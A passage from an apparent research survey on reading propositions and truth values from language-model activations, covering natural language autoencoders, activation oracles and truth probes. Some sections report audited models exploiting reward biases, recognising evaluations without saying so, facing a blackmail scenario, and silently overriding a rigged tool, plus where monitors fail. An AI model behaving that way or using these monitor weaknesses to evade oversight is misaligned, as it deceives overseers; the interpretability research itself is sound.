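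new Alice = (I − P) Alice + P Bob
new Bob = (I − P) Bob + P Alice

Feng and colleagues used the same formula to exchange bindings. After reading "Alice is taller than Bob", an edited model should answer "Bob" when asked who is taller and "Alice" when asked who is shorter. Both questions are necessary because an edit that only made the model more likely to say "Bob" would change the first answer but not the second. The features for Alice and Bob should stay active, and the same edit in a random subspace of equal size should have little effect.

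For negation, the text could say that Alice is taller than Bob and that Carol is not taller than Dave. An edit that moves the "not" to the first statement should change the answers about both pairs. If only one answer changes, the edit has added or removed a general mark of negation without moving it from one proposition to the other.

After an edit, the decoded proposition should change along with the model's answers. If only the proposition changes, the method may be decoding information that the model doesn't use. If only the answers change, the edit has affected something that the method doesn't decode.

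A harder version would reuse a name in a different role, as in "Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Carol." Bob is the shorter person in the first sentence and the taller in the second, so a method that gave him one role for the whole text would get one proposition wrong. The cell-based paper acknowledges that it did not study how a model numbers an item that is an attribute in one statement and an entity in the next.

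## Decoders that describe activations in sentences

A language model trained to describe activations can write "Alice is taller than Bob" directly, whereas a binding layer has to assemble it from parts. The model's output has propositional form, including the roles of Alice and Bob and any negation, and nobody has to list the propositions in advance. But language models write well-formed sentences about almost anything, so the form of the output is no evidence that the activation had the same structure.

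### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation h, from one token at one layer, goes into the prompt where a word's embedding would normally be. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description without seeing h, and a learned linear step turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and researchers report the result as the fraction of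 variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean‖²)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if the reconstructor can accurately reconstruct the activation from it.

This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to the chosen token, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

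The summaries may introduce errors, because the prompt asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser therefore first learned to describe internal states from another model's guesses about them. Later training can remove some of what it learned from the summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that added the same irrelevant sentence about Carthage to every summary. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. This was an easy case, though, because a sentence that never varies can't help distinguish one activation from another.

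#### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The decoder's descriptions of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in a description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

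Another edit comes closer to changing a proposition. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steering with the resulting vector made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt containing the same claim. The edit also replaced one concept with another instead of swapping the roles of two concepts.

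In a third test, AI agents audited a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the model's training data. However, the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, whose training had included documents about those biases. Its descriptions could therefore have drawn on what the verbaliser retained from that training as well as on the activations. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular token.

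NLAs also confabulate. For a text about Korean royal records, one description included a historical source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading descriptions for themes. This is a problem for recovering propositions, because who did what to whom, and whether a sentence contains "not", are usually details.

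### Decoders that answer questions

An older approach trains the decoder to answer questions. Pan and colleagues' LatentQA dataset (2024) pairs activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know. In one example, a user asks an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers record activations from the exchange that follows, but not from the instruction itself, and train the decoder to answer that the assistant will bring up such paradoxes.

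Karvonen and colleagues extended this in *Activation Oracles* (2025) by training decoders, which they call oracles, on several kinds of task. In one demonstration, a model played a game in which it hinted at the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle named the word from the model's activations. Oracles could also recover facts about people that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input.

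*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains one way to feed activations to an oracle. The oracle's prompt contains ten placeholder tokens, one for each of the last ten tokens of the original text. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation r becomes

new r = r + s‖r‖ (h / ‖h‖)

where h is the activation from the model under study and s sets the strength. The question follows the placeholders. An oracle asked "Who is taller?" has to supply the answer, whereas "Is Alice taller than Bob?" gives it the whole proposition and leaves only a yes or no. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent either way. They also found an oracle's inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle something plausible to build on.

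*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) puts a sparse list of concepts between the activation and the decoder, which makes it easier to see what an answer is based on. But if nothing in the list marks the roles, the decoder has to guess them, and its answer will be just as grammatical as if they had been marked.

### Where the answers come from

A decoder could give correct answers by recovering only the input text from the activation and then responding to that text as any language model would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this possibility, known as text inversion, among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

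*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses two tests of whether a decoder's answers reflect anything beyond the input text. The first gives a language model the original text and no activations. This model matched or beat the decoders on questions about features of the text, so success on such questions does not show that a decoder has extracted anything beyond the text. The second trains a separate model to reconstruct the input from an activation at layer 15 of Llama 3, then has a language model answer from the reconstruction. If these answers are as good as the decoder's, the decoder's answers may reflect only the input text.

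*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* shows the difficulty in harder tasks. When a logic puzzle lacked essential information, an oracle could not identify what was confusing the model. It did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but editing the text suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. The researchers also tested the oracle on Chinese models that censor certain topics. A post on these experiments, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, notes that the oracle was a fine-tuned version of Qwen that had already learned the censored facts, and that it answered more readily when given no activations.

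This does not explain every result. The same oracles could detect that someone had steered a model's activations before the steering affected the model's text, so they could not have inferred it from the text. The facts that Karvonen and colleagues recovered were also absent from the input, although in such cases researchers still need to rule out the oracle's general knowledge as the source.

A decoder's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that oracles fine-tuned on a concept could become unable to report it, even though a linear probe still found it inside the oracle. They were usually confident when they failed.

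If a decoder recovers the input text perfectly, writing "Rome is north of Paris" for one activation and "Paris is north of Rome" for another, the activations must preserve word order. But the model could preserve word order without working out which city the sentence places farther north or treating the sentence as true.

### What reconstruction can show

An NLA's description must contain enough information to rebuild the activation, a safeguard that question-answering decoders lack. Šekrst and Geld object that this tests whether the description identifies the activation, not whether it is correct. A false description can identify an activation if the reconstructor has learned which activations usually go with that description.

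The arithmetic shows how little the roles might matter to the score. Suppose an activation is

h = c + s a r

where c is everything unrelated to the roles, r is a direction of length 1, and s is +1 if Alice is the taller and −1 if Bob is, with each equally common. A description that captures everything except s leaves an error of a². One that captures everything but reverses the roles leaves an error of (2a)², or 4a². If a² is 1 per cent of the total variance, the FVE is 0.99 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. Real NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8, so they could lose the roles entirely and still have most of their error elsewhere. Training does reward getting the roles right in this example, but a description has limited space, and other details may improve the score more.

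The words near a token can also account for much of the score by themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA given the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The paper's other evaluations did not suggest that this copying was yet a major problem, but a reconstruction can be good without any account of what the model is doing with the words.

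Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested single claims using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He had another model change one claim in a description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", so that the claim no longer fitted the conversation. He then ran both versions through the reconstructor and checked which result was closer to the real activation.

| Alternative description | How often the original came closer |
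|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% (35 conversations; chance is 50%) |

The 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the figure is compatible with chance. Reconstructions from the original descriptions missed the activation by about 22 degrees. Altering the claims increased this error by an average of only 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

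Denamganaï's test relies on the original descriptions being true. Since NLAs confabulate, some of the original claims were probably false too, which would push the result towards chance. He also did not test role swaps or negation. Shuffling all the words of a description damaged the reconstruction about seven times as much as paraphrasing it, so the reconstructor responds to word order, but this does not show whether it would respond to exchanging two names.

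### Swapping the roles

A direct check would compare a decoder's descriptions of "The doctor treated the patient" and "The patient treated the doctor". Researchers could record the activation at the full stop of each sentence and have the decoder describe each activation several times. The decoder's prompt is the same in both cases, so a consistent difference between the descriptions must come from the activations. The second sentence is more informative, because a decoder that received only the concepts would probably write the first. Passive versions, such as "The patient was treated by the doctor", would show whether the descriptions follow the roles or only the word order.

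This would show that the activation contains the roles, but not that the model uses what the decoder reads. For that, researchers could patch activations from the second sentence into a run on the first, at an earlier layer and only at some tokens, and let the later layers continue. They would then ask the model who treated whom and read the description at a later token. (If they patched the very activation that the verbaliser reads, this would be the simpler test again.)

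As in the intervention test for proposition readers, the roles in the description should swap along with the model's answer. If neither swaps, the patch may have been too weak. The same design would work for negation, with "The doctor did not treat the patient" as the second sentence.

No one appears to have published this check. Dawlah and colleagues, who tested the verbalisable workspace for roles, propose comparing it with NLAs on Gemma-3-27B-IT. They also suggest patching in the activation from the opposite-role sentence as a control for their own steering experiment. They report neither. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) already offers a suitable decoder for layer 41 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The closest published test of structure may be in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which finds compositional structure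 in NLAs using word analogies. An analogy tests whether a difference between two words carries over to another pair, and a decoder could pass that test without keeping track of who did what in a sentence.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is also in sentences, with roles, negation and often an explicit attitude, as in "suppose that". Chalmers considers it as one route to propositional interpretability, alongside probes and SAEs. People can read it without a second model to translate it, and the earlier words are part of the model's input as it continues, so they can affect the answer. But the chain of thought may omit something that influenced the answer, or include reasons that did not influence it.

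Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared activation descriptions with the model's written output to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

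The NLA measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measure would change in the same way if the model represented only that a prompt looked artificial. That differs from representing "I am being tested", but the verbaliser might produce the same sentence for both.

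On one evaluation, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the chain of thought mentioned a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did, the reverse of the other evaluations. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark did not mention a test, so the difference was not only due to random sampling, which can easily miss a short remark in a long response.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the two methods share a problem, because in both cases training produces text alongside a process, and people treat the text as a report on that process. Researchers can sometimes check the report with other methods. In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues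 then traced which SAE features had contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool, and contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's result.

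## How models separate true statements from false ones

If a decoder or a set of probes recovered "Rome is north of Paris" from a model's activations, we would know which proposition the model was representing, but not whether it represented that proposition as true. Researchers usually look for the truth value separately, by giving a model statements known to be true or false and comparing the activations. They often find a difference, but true and false statements also tend to differ in other ways, so it is harder to tell what the difference represents.

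### Five readings of "represents as false"

Let q be the proposition that Rome is north of Paris. The claim that a model represents q as false is easy to confuse with four other claims, each of which can be true even if the model does not represent q as false.

| Claim about the model | How it could hold without the model representing q as false |
|---|---|
| It does not represent q as true | It has no information about which city is further north |
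| It represents not-q | It has read "Rome is not north of Paris" and represents what the sentence says without accepting it |
| It represents that some source says q is false | It has read that Alice thinks Rome is not north of Paris, and represents her opinion |
| It represents q as improbable text | It represents only that people rarely write such a sentence |

A probe whose only outputs are "true" and "false" will produce one of them even when the model has no information about the statement. The classifier that Li, Nye and Andreas trained on text games avoided this with a third label, "unknown".

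A model can also represent a negation without rejecting the statement it negates. When a well-informed model reads "Paris is not north of Rome", it should represent that negation while still treating "Paris is north of Rome" as true. In classical logic, q is false exactly when not-q is true, so a model could use a single state for rejecting q and accepting not-q. But it could also use two states, one that marks q as false and another that adds "not" to the arrangement of concepts in q and marks the result as true.

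Improbability is an obvious rival to falsity because language models learn by predicting text. The two come apart for popular misconceptions and obscure facts.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early supervised truth probe in 2023. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes it as a small four-layer network that read activations from the language model OPT-6.7b. The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and inventions. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

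Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for the larger LLaMA-30b and added a seventh topic, capitals. Accuracy on the topic left out of training ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, although they kept the best of ten probes for each result, and the capitals topic overlapped with the cities topic.

They doubted that such results showed a representation of truth, because a supervised probe learns to predict the experimenters' labels. On these datasets, a probe would also have scored well by detecting whether a sentence was "true and commonly believed", "true and free of negation" or "believed by person X". Better datasets can rule out some of these properties, but experimenters can only use statements they can label with confidence, and such statements are usually also verifiable and widely accepted. Simpler properties may contribute too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes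 that Azaria and Mitchell found their probes' outputs correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a method that avoids labels, called **contrast-consistent search** (CCS). It starts with yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts must be right, even if the researchers don't know which.

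CCS records the model's activation for each text. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If y and n are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, training minimises the average of

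loss = (y + n − 1)² + min(y, n)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, which would give a loss of 0.25. If the probabilities are y = 0.9 and n = 0.1, the loss is only 0.01.

But the loss is also 0.01 if y = 0.1 and n = 0.9. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights and constant swaps the two cases, so training finds a direction but doesn't determine which end corresponds to true statements. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling of the ends gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe could not score below 50 per cent. They suggest that sentences with "and" could determine the sign without labels. As with the reflection argument, this works only if we already know that the word means "and" rather than "or".

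Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent. The models' own answers, corrected for a preference for one answer, were 67.2 per cent accurate, and a supervised probe reached 83.7 per cent. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

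Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection with truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs y = 1 and n = 0 for questions with the property, and y = 0 and n = 1 for the rest. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, since a linear probe may be unable to produce these outputs. The probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

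Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when another feature of the text is prominent. They gave prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained a film review, the answer "positive" or "negative", and finally a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Many CCS probes instead sorted the texts perfectly by the added word, as did two standard unsupervised methods.

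In a more realistic version, the text described Alice as an expert and stated her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, so they tracked what a source said rather than what was true. The activations still formed smaller groups by actual sentiment, so that information remained but was less prominent. When the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion of the particular text, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view on the relevant questions.

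Levinstein and Herrmann had trouble with CCS even without adding a distraction. On simple sentences and their negations, their probes achieved low loss but only 50 to 57 per cent accuracy. Most had learned to detect negation, despite a normalisation step meant to remove that difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a stronger normalisation, applied within clusters of activations, to suppress prominent features unrelated to knowledge. This may stop probes from picking up distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed", but it can't by itself show whether an opinion that a probe still detects belongs to the model or to a character in the text.

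### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled statements in 2023 with a simple way to find a truth direction:

t = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where in the model to look, and found information about truth at the statement's final token. They also intervened along truth directions to try to make a model treat false statements as true and true statements as false. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), they found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on other topics, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

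Levinstein and Herrmann had found the same failure in their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range across three layers of LLaMA-30b.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, after training on the affirmative versions and on the other topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
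| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

An accuracy of 37 per cent is odd, since a probe that had learned nothing relevant should score about 50. To score lower, the probe must be responding to something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsity in negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues describe this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

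h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same when a statement is affirmative, but with negated statements it runs the opposite way, so the false ones lie further along it.

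Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, with coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). After we subtract μ, true affirmative statements lie at (1, 1.5) and false ones at (−1, −1.5). A probe trained only on these statements will learn the direction (1, 1.5).

| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | Position | Score along (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is north of Rome | 1 | 1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Rome is north of Paris | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
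| Rome is not north of Paris | 1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| Paris is not north of Rome | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. The first coordinate alone would sort all four correctly, but training a probe only on affirmative statements does not favor that coordinate.

If t_G has length g and t_P has length m, affirmative statements score ±(g² + m²) and negated ones ±(g² − m²). When m is larger than g, false negated statements score higher than true ones. When the lengths are equal, true and false negated statements get the same score. When m is smaller, the probe still separates true negated statements from false ones, but by less than it separates affirmative statements. For example, if g is 1 and m is 0.5, affirmative statements score ±1.25 and negated ones ±0.75.

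#### From layer to layer

All three cases occur in the same model, at different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

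On affirmative statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then rose, and the probes worked well in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 in a closely related model, where their affirmative probe failed to separate true negated statements from false ones, as the formula predicts when g and m are equal.

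Probes in early layers separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. They could not have done this if the model's state marked only whether a sentence was negated, because all affirmative statements would then get the same score. Poulis and colleagues infer that these probes mainly capture polarity, but the product τp in the formula suggests that t_P marks whether a sentence would be true without any "not". The product is positive for both "Paris is north of Rome" and "Paris is not north of Rome", and negative for the two sentences that put Rome first. These tests do not show how the model does this for a sentence about Paris and France. It may work out whether the city and country match before it applies the negation, or it may represent only that the words "Paris" and "France" often appear together.

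A probe can also get negations backwards because it has memorised pairs from the affirmative statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, with no access to a language model. Marks and Tegmark's negated set repeats every city-country pair from the affirmative set with "not" inserted and the label reversed. One flexible classifier had memorised some of the pairs and scored 35 per cent accuracy on the negated set. Memorised pairs can't explain all of the failures, however. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored 37 to 41 per cent on negated scientific facts without having seen the affirmative versions, and an AUROC close to 0 is a much more complete reversal than 35 per cent accuracy.

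#### Training on both polarities

To address this, Bürger and colleagues train on affirmative and negated statements together and estimate t_G and t_P separately. When they left one topic out of training, t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with AUROCs close to 1. Along t_P, AUROCs were close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found no third major direction when they added statements with "and" or "or" and German translations.

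They also built a classifier that combines t_G with a direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. It was 94 per cent accurate on new topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. Most of the improvement on negation therefore seems to come from including negated statements in training. On role-played conversations, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem from a buyer, the classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression, although these conversations came from only 26 scenarios.

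Researchers still disagree about how general the negation failure is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and suggests that the failure depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. Poulis and colleagues' results complicate such comparisons. Two models may differ only in how early t_G overtakes t_P, so comparing one layer from each could make one model look consistent and the other inconsistent.

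### How far truth directions carry over

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth directions on a wider range of statements: those true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as matters of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within a story, so a probe that groups it with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" does not show whether the model represents it as a fact about the real world.

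The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, as expected, because its training labels were the reverse of literal truth.

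Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each. They conclude that a general direction exists alongside narrower ones, though probes trained on one dataset may miss it. But the combined probe had to place true statements at opposite ends depending on whether the prompt asked for dishonesty, so it can't have marked literal truth throughout. It is better described as a probe for honesty relative to what the user expects.

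*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if researchers fit a probe only in contexts where the model complies with a prescribed answer, they cannot separate truth from that answer. Testing on more examples of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. By fitting on mixed contexts, the study recovered the true value with an AUROC of 1.000 in one model's final layer, but this required labelled examples in which the possible targets, such as the truth and the prescribed answer, differed.

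How well a probe works also depends on the difficulty of the statement. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts mostly did not work on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Performance on arithmetic declined similarly as the number of operations increased. The study labeled claims by whether they were correct and did not check whether the model could answer them. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the model's mistakes, in which case even a perfect readout of what the model represents as true would score below 1.

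The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in some layers, and probes trained on bare statements became much less accurate in certain layers. Prompts that asked the model to assess correctness could also improve transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts in bare statements, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with these prompts.

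A large angle between two directions does not by itself show that a model has two notions of truth. Activations vary along relatively few dimensions, and two probes can differ greatly along the others but still classify every statement the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes using a similarity measure that weights each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it. This weighted similarity predicted almost all of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine predicted much less (0.56). A close link with transfer is expected because the weighted measure is equivalent to correlating the two probes' scores on the test statements, but the measure is still a better guide than the raw angle.

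Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, but they fitted the directions separately in each model. *Social Priors* (2026) tested whether a single direction transfers between closely related models, by fitting t_G on Qwen3-32B and applying the same vector to 15 fine-tuned versions of that model. AUROCs on new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. However, at a threshold that passed 1 per cent of false statements, only half of the true ones passed in the median model.

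Models may classify familiar text more easily. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning and used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, to estimate how far each version was from the training data. It concludes that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to that data. This does not show that the probes measure only how probable a sentence is. If they did, unfamiliar true statements should move towards the false end of the probe's scale. A loss of separation between true and false statements could also mean that the model often fails to recognise a fact in unusual wording.

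### A truth value without a proposition

Even a probe that classified every statement correctly would give only part of what the claim about Rome and Paris requires. As Levinstein and Herrmann describe the method, researchers generate the statements and feed them to the model, while the probe receives only an activation and outputs one number. If it outputs 0.02 for "Rome is north of Paris", the researchers know which statement the number concerns because they chose the statement. The probe might also output 0.02 for "Cats are reptiles", so the number alone doesn't identify the statement.

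It can be unclear which proposition a truth score describes. This hardly matters when the input is a single simple sentence, but it matters a great deal for monitoring, where a model reads or writes long passages and nobody has marked which proposition to check. For example, "Alice thinks that Rome is north of Paris" may be true as a whole while the clause about the cities is false, and a single score at the full stop does not show which of the two it describes. Similarly, a low score for "Paris is north of Rome and Rome is north of Berlin" could come from the second half or from the conjunction as a whole.

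The propositional probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt have the opposite limitation. They output a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), but no separate value for whether the model treats it as true. Combining the two methods would require evidence that a truth value belongs to a particular proposition. One could give a model two statements about different people, only one of which contradicts the earlier text, and then switch which one does. The low score should move to the newly contradicted statement. An average score for the passage would not be enough, because it would stay the same after the switch.

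### Controls for the claim

To claim that a model represents a given statement as false, researchers need to rule out other interpretations and show which proposition the model assigns that truth value to. Between them, studies have met most of these requirements at least in part, but no single study has met them all.

| Control | What it guards against | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Score affirmative and negated statements separately | A probe that ignores "not" or detects only "not" | Levinstein and Herrmann; Bürger and colleagues; Poulis and colleagues; *Social Priors* |
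| Test on topics left out of training | Clues specific to one topic | Levinstein and Herrmann; Bürger and colleagues |
| Compare with wording alone and vary how familiar the text is | Surface clues and improbable text | *How High Is 0.6?* for wording; *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* for familiarity |
| Make a source's opinion or the prescribed answer conflict with the truth | Reading what someone says or expects | Farquhar and colleagues; Ying and colleagues; *The Truth Was Never Gone* |
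| Include an "unknown" category | Treating missing information as falsity | Li, Nye and Andreas |
| Include claims on which the model and the facts may differ | Reading the actual truth value instead of the model's version | *Social Priors*, in part |
| Change the activation and check the model's answers | Information that the model does not use | Marks and Tegmark; Ying and colleagues |
| Recover the statement from the activation | A truth value with no identified proposition | None of the truth-probe studies |

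The wording baseline is necessary, but it can't show whether a probe measures improbability. *How High Is 0.6?* found that classifiers using only wording scored close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so simple word patterns can't explain most of the probes' success. But unlike a language model, those classifiers had no information about ordinary text, so they couldn't detect that "Paris is in France" is a more common sentence than "Paris is in Japan". To test for improbability, researchers would need true and false statements to which the model assigns equal probability.

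Tests equally need statements the model gets wrong, because otherwise the labels match the model's own view. *Social Priors* comes closest to providing such statements. Its models were fine-tuned on different descriptions of the world, and the paper compared each model's scores for claims from its own description with its scores for claims from three rival descriptions. The paper also negated the claims. If t_G marks what a model accepts, negation should lower the scores of claims from the model's own description and raise the scores of claims from the rival ones, whether or not the claims are actually true.

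In recent work, interventions have produced the weakest results. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions, and measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong one. Most directions specific to one kind of truth widened this gap slightly, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction, which was better for detection, narrowed it by 0.07. Bürger and colleagues left interventions on their two directions to future work.

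An intervention for "Rome is north of Paris" should also change more than the verdict "true" or "false". As in the test for proposition readers, it should change the model's answers about which of the two cities is further north and which is further south, but not its answers about Oslo and Berlin.

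## From content to attitude

A model can represent that Rome is north of Paris without believing it. These four sentences all contain the same proposition, but each speaker does something different with it.

| Sentence | What the speaker does with the proposition |
|---|---|
| Rome is north of Paris. | Asserts it |
| If Rome is north of Paris, the map is upside down. | Considers what would follow from it |
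| I wish Rome were north of Paris. | Wants it to be true |
| Alice thinks that Rome is north of Paris. | Ascribes it to Alice |

In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach, who credited the idea to Gottlob Frege, used sentences with "if" to separate content from assertion:

If Rome is north of Paris, the map is upside down.
Rome is north of Paris.
Therefore, the map is upside down.

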